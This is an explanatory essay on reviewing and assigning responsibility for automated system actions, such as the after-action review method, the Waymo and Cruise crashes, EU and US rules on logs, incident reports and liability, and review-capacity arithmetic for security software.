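The US Army developed after-action review, a structured discussion held after training exercises, in the 1970s. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, Oregon State University, 2021) adapts it for one person assessing an AI system. A facilitator first explains the rules and the system's objective. The reviewer then repeats four steps for each group of decisions: say what should happen, watch and describe what does happen, explain why it happened, and decide whether to let the system make such decisions and what to change. In the third step, reviewers give their own explanation before they see the system's, so they can compare the two.

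In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested a version of the method on 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. The participants watched an AI player lose a game and looked for ten known faults in its reasoning. One fault was predicting that a damaged base would regain health, which the game's rules do not allow. All the participants saw the same explanatory diagram of the moves and results the AI had considered, but only one of the two groups followed the review method.

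| Average per person | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten faults found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that identified a real fault | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The group with the method found about three times as many faults. The paper's claim that this group was "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault comes from an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. The group also spent more time on the task, so some of the gain may come from effort rather than from the order of the questions.

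The diagram came from the search the AI had used to choose its moves, so it was far closer to a faithful explanation than an account written afterwards by a language model. But people who had only the diagram missed 92 per cent of the faults. Reviewers need to know how to go through an explanation, even a faithful one, for it to be of much use to them.

Even with the method, people missed three quarters of the faults, and most of their reports were false alarms. Khanna and colleagues also exaggerated some of the faults to make them noticeable. They told everyone beforehand that the AI would lose, so the experiment cannot show whether the method protects against hindsight or outcome bias. It also doesn't isolate the value of predicting first, because both groups made predictions.

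A later tool adapts the same idea to mixed teams of people and AI agents. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (2025) describes synchronised video from each team member's point of view, a timeline of events, and a language model that answers questions about both. The timeline can include what an agent believed at each moment, which helps reviewers judge the agent on what it knew at the time. The language model's answers need the same checks as any other incident account.

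### Better than whom in Santa Monica?

After its car hit a girl in Santa Monica in January 2026, Waymo claimed that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, while its car had slowed to under 6 mph. How the car's driving is judged depends heavily on which driver it is compared with.

The human in the claim is a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always has their eyes on the conflict, apparently the one that Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) calls NIEON. Comparison with this model is a demanding test of reactions. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 dangerous situations based on real fatal crashes. The model driver prevented 10 of the collisions and Waymo's software prevented 12. The researchers acknowledge that no human driver is always so attentive.

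They also distinguish staying out of a dangerous situation from responding once in it, and their study measures only the response. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks this leaves out the main issue in Santa Monica. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues for comparing the robotaxi with a careful and competent driver, who would have become more cautious near a school at drop-off time, before any child stepped out.

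A rough calculation suggests that driving 4 or 5 mph slower could have made up for the human's slower reaction. If both brake at 8 m/s², Waymo's figures imply that the modelled human begins to brake about 0.26 seconds later than the car. Had the human approached at 12 mph instead of 17, the impact would have been at about 2 mph. At any approach speed below about 13 mph, the human would have hit the girl at a lower speed than Waymo's car did. The calculation assumes that she would have been in the same place, although a slower car would have given her more time to move.

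Koopman's argument could be hindsight, since a child stepping out seems more predictable to people who know that one did. But the school, the hour and the waiting vehicles were all there before she appeared. Reviewers could test his view by watching recordings of many school drop-offs, each stopped before the outcome is shown, and writing down a suitable speed for each. If reviewers who don't know which recording ends in a collision also choose less than 17 mph for this street, his objection does not depend on hindsight. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, including what the girl was doing before she emerged.

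Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?*, a newsletter article, also considers the average driver, a weaker standard because the average includes the worst drivers. Reviewers can also make two comparisons that don't involve human drivers. The first is whether the car followed its own rules, which shows whether the software worked as intended but not whether those rules were sound. Uber's software, for example, followed its rules when it delayed braking in Tempe. The second is whether a better system would have avoided the collision. This is a fair test of the original decision only if the better system was available at the time, because engineers may have built a later version with this crash in mind.

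Besides reaction speed, NHTSA is examining whether this car was cautious enough and how Waymo intended its cars to behave around schools. As of September 2026, the NTSB had not published a probable cause.

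## Assigning responsibility and acting on the findings

After judging an action, reviewers have to decide who is responsible for it and what should change. Nobody approved the action itself, so they have to assign responsibility based on decisions that people made earlier.

The maker decided how the system detects danger and chooses a response, and what it records. The operator, such as a robotaxi company or a firm that runs security software, decided where to use the system and whether to keep it up to date. Someone also set its limits, such as how much evidence it needs before it acts, and a supervisor may have been watching at the time. One company can hold several of these roles. Waymo designs its driving system and runs the cars, whereas a company that uses Microsoft's Defender relies on Microsoft's detectors but chooses which machines to exempt from isolation.

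One reasonable way to divide responsibility is by what each party could have changed in the time they had. By this standard, a supervisor who had 1.1 seconds to press a button is not responsible for a car's hard braking, but the engineers who chose the braking threshold are, because they had months to consider it.

### Blaming the nearest person

When an automated system fails, blame often falls on the human operator, who may have had little control over the system but was visibly at the controls. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

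The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this argument. In 2019 Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 they charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Nobody faced charges for designing software that discarded the pedestrian's previous positions, or for cutting the operators in each car from two to one.

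Even if Elish is right, the operator was partly responsible. She was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to brake. Excusing supervisors altogether would also give them less reason to watch. But Uber had asked her to wait for a rare failure in a system that nearly always works, which people do badly. The NTSB listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators among the causes, while the criminal case dealt only with her.

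Companies can reduce this risk by checking beforehand that a supervisor could intervene. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* notes that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer, the decisions they may take, and what should prompt them to step in. For an action that takes less than a second, an accurate record would state that nobody can step in, so that the people who set the limits answer for the action.

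### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act has detailed rules on records and explanations for "high-risk" systems, but few of them apply directly to the fast systems described so far. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces this year's amendment, shows that the Act leaves most duties for cars and aircraft to their own EU safety laws. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include algorithmic trading or most network defence. It does include safety components of critical infrastructure, but ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes these as systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and excludes components used only for cybersecurity.

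The rules would apply, for example, to software that closes a valve when it detects a leak in a gas network. The main duties for uses on the list begin on 2 December 2027, instead of the original date of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products that remain under the Act, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. It does not require a record of reasons. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months. That minimum would be too short for a slow attack on an agent's memory, like the one in the earlier example. The organisation must also assign oversight to people with the necessary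 competence, training and authority, and suspend the system if it has reason to think that following the instructions for use may create a risk.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging only inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough to comply with the article, because many failures come from unclear delegation or failed oversight. When a system acts without approval, the logs would also need to record who set its limits and who had the power to withdraw it.

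The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if someone died. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the limit is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows an incomplete first report and then requires an investigation. It also requires the provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This gives investigators a chance to preserve the version they would need for a replay.

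It is unclear how much this reporting duty covers today. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the delay applies only to the chapter on high-risk systems, so the reporting duty, which is in another chapter, formally took effect in August 2026. But the delayed chapter also contains the rules that define a high-risk system.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that significantly affects them. The European Commission's *Article 86* requires the explanation to be "clear and meaningful" and to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not apply to critical infrastructure, so a household that lost its gas supply when the software closed the valve could not use it to demand an explanation.

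### When a product is too complex to explain

The new EU Product Liability Directive addresses the problem through compensation. CMS's *New evidence law in product liability* (2025) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put it into national law. The directive covers software and applies to products that go on the market after that date.

An injured person normally has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is difficult if the manufacturer holds all the data. *EU Product Liability Directive 101* explains that a court may order the manufacturer to disclose evidence if this is necessary and proportionate. Freshfields' *Product risks today* adds that the court can presume a defect if the company does not comply. Under a rule like this, Tesla would have risked that presumption if it had failed to produce the Key Largo crash data when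 a court ordered it to.

A further presumption helps claimants when disclosure is not enough. Under the rule described in Chambers' *The New Product Liability Directive*, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove what the court has presumed.

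Suppose a car brakes hard for an awning's shadow on an empty street and a motorcyclist hits it from behind. The rider cannot show what the car's neural network responded to, but can show that the same model has stopped on other empty streets. If the court presumes a defect, the manufacturer has to produce evidence that there was none. It could replay the recording through the network, but a replay with the shadow removed might prove the rider right. A manufacturer that kept no camera images could not run this test.

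The directive therefore puts a manufacturer that has no explanation at a disadvantage. It does not ensure that the explanation is faithful, because a manufacturer may also win with a plausible account that the other side cannot test.

### Crash reports and market controls in the United States

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles under a standing order. Under the June 2025 version, they must report a crash within five days of learning that it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The order applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. For fully automated driving, companies also send monthly reports of less serious crashes. Companies describe what happened on the report form and can ask NHTSA to keep that narrative confidential, but the form does not require them to show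 why the software acted.

In financial markets, the SEC's market access rule partly settles in advance who is responsible when something goes wrong. It makes a broker responsible for the orders it sends to an exchange, including those from its customers' algorithms. The broker must have controls that block orders that exceed set financial limits or look like errors, and must keep those controls under its direct control. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

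In the SEC's first case under this rule, in 2013, Knight Capital paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 per cent of what it had lost in 45 minutes. The SEC penalised Knight for inadequate controls, regardless of what had triggered the faulty software, and also found its chief executive's certification inadequate. A regulator can therefore hold a firm to its limits without first establishing what caused each trade.

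### Does any of these rules require a faithful explanation?

| Rule | What it requires after the event | Standard for the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, logs | Keep logs for at least six months | None, because logs cover events |
| AI Act, incidents | Report, investigate and correct | A likely causal link between the system and the harm |
| AI Act, right to explanation | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | "Clear and meaningful" |
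| Product Liability Directive | Disclose evidence if ordered | Must persuade a court |
| US crash reporting | Send a report with a narrative | An account of events, with no tested reason |
| US market access rule | Review and certify controls every year | None |

None of these rules requires an explanation to name the real cause of a decision. The duty to investigate incidents comes closest, but investigators can find that a system caused harm without finding what inside it caused the action. A draft EU code for general-purpose AI models asked companies for a root-cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that the EU had not described how to conduct one or what information to base it on.

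Laws against false statements still apply, but they work best when someone can compare the statement with a record. A regulator could better judge whether an explanation is faithful by asking for the results of counterfactual replays.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, showed how an accurate account can mislead. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

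Cruise's first public statements described the other driver's collision and its own car's braking, but not the dragging. Its first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Its staff played video of the crash to regulators without mentioning that the car had moved a second time. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate later found that internet problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing the whole video. The firm found poor judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that the evidence established an intent to mislead them.

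The omission harmed Cruise far more than the initial collision would have. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company soon stopped driverless operations nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete reports, and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

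A reviewer with only the first account would have blamed the human driver and ended the investigation. The part it left out revealed a fault in Cruise's software, which had mistaken the impact for one from the side and so tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying still. Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the fault.

Video was enough to expose this omission because it showed the car's movement. If Cruise had disclosed the dragging but said that the car pulled over to make room for an ambulance, the video would have fitted that reason just as well, and regulators would have needed the decision log to find the mistaken classification.

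### Blame-free investigation and lawsuits

People speak more openly when what they say can't be used against them. Under international aviation rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is therefore to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, lawyers can't use the NTSB's reports on probable cause as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but they can use facts its investigators gathered. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to NASA's confidential aviation reporting scheme can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

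*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar voluntary, anonymised database for AI incidents. It also calls for mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and suggests that insurers require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Several contributors work for insurers, which would benefit from better loss data, but this does not weaken the case for collecting it.

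Lawsuits discourage candour because an engineer's guess about a fault can become evidence against the employer. A company may therefore prefer a narrow explanation that is easy to defend. Ezell and colleagues point out that developers also have poor incentives to share some of their findings with outsiders.

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over evidence it does not volunteer, as happened in the Key Largo case. A confidential reporting scheme would have been little help there, because it depends on someone deciding to report. Blame-free investigation probably works better for honest mistakes, and legal compulsion for obtaining missing data. Protecting what people say while requiring companies to hand over logs and recordings would keep much of the benefit of both.

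### Judging the action whatever its cause

If the real cause is so hard to establish, perhaps reviewers should stop looking for it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend a version of this view in *Justifiability and AI*. They distinguish a *motivating reason*, which moves someone to act, from a *normative reason*, which counts in favour of the action. In one of their examples, a man donates blood to find out whether he has an infectious disease. His motive explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

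Babic and colleagues argue that tools for explaining AI are meant to reveal the reason that motivated a decision but fail to do so. Reviewers should instead ask whether there were good reasons for the decision. An appeals court does roughly this when it examines the reasons a trial judge gave without trying to discover what privately moved the judge. Babic and colleagues also point out that people trust paracetamol because of the testing and institutions behind it, although scientists still do not fully understand how it works. They conclude that people can trust a model that nobody can explain if it is reliable and justifiable.

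This approach suits fast actions in some ways. A reviewer can judge whether braking was right from what the cameras could see and the limits people had set, even if the system's internal calculations are gone. It is also acceptable to write the justification later, because it does not claim to report what happened inside the machine. Babic and colleagues want people to do this moral reasoning, but doubt that it makes sense for every prediction in algorithmic trading. Reviewers there could instead ask whether the firm's limits were justified.

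The objection is that a system that acts correctly from the wrong cause will fail next time, as with the car that braked for a shadow. Babic and colleagues partly answer this by requiring the model to be reliable as well as justifiable, and the car is not reliable. But its unreliability is hard to detect. If most of the test recordings come from sunny streets, the car may pass, and only a replay of the one justified stop would reveal the fault.

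Their own analogy also allows that the causes of a decision can matter. They acknowledge that an appeals court would want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe, even if the written reasons were sound. A bribe is irrelevant to the merits of a case, just as a shadow is irrelevant to whether someone is in the road.

Whether the information available justified this action is therefore the better standard for deciding if it was right and if anyone deserves blame for it. Before deciding whether the system should stay in use, reviewers also need the best evidence they can get about the cause.

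### What a finding should change

The right change depends on what went wrong. If a system responded to the right things but acted too readily, people can raise its threshold for acting, though it will then miss more real dangers. If the car mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, a higher threshold is a poor remedy because it may also keep the car from braking for faint images of real pedestrians. Engineers need to correct the perception software and rerun it on the recordings, including those of earlier justified stops.

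If an agent isolated the wrong server because it hadn't checked the evidence, its operator can narrow its authority. For example, the agent might still isolate workstations without approval but need approval for servers until its logs show that it checks the evidence first. When reviewers can't find the cause because data are missing, they should name the missing item and have the system start storing it so that the next review doesn't fail for the same reason.

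Withdrawing a system makes sense when a repeat of the failure could kill someone and no tested change would prevent it. A change can sometimes prevent a repeat even when the full cause is unknown. After the Qantas dive, Airbus made the flight computers safe against false spikes, although nobody knew what had produced them. Without such protection, uncertainty about the cause is a reason to stop using the system, or at least the function that failed.

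### How many actions a team can review

All of this depends on people having time to review the actions. Suppose security software isolates 400 devices each working day, and four analysts can each spend five hours a day on reviews, for a total of 20 hours. If two difficult cases need replays that take four hours each, the remaining 12 hours allow 36 reviews of 20 minutes. The team can therefore examine 38 of the 400 actions, or 9.5 per cent.

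If reviewers use 16 of the short reviews for complaints and important machines, they have 20 left for actions chosen at random. As in the earlier example of uneventful actions, they need about 300 random reviews for a 95 per cent chance of finding a fault that affects 1 per cent of actions. At 20 a day, this takes 15 working days, during which the software makes 6,000 isolations, about 60 of them faulty.

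This assumes that analysts recognise the fault whenever they see it. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, people using a structured method found fewer than a quarter of the known faults in a game-playing AI. If analysts recognised the fault only a quarter of the times they saw it, they would need about 1,200 random reviews, or 60 working days, and the number of faulty isolations would reach about 240 by then.

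The person who sets the software's limits should decide beforehand whether that number is acceptable. If it is too high, the company can hire more analysts, improve its review method, or let the software act alone on fewer devices. If the software isolated 100 devices a day and analysts still reviewed 20 isolations at random, about 60 faulty isolations would occur in those 60 days instead of 240.
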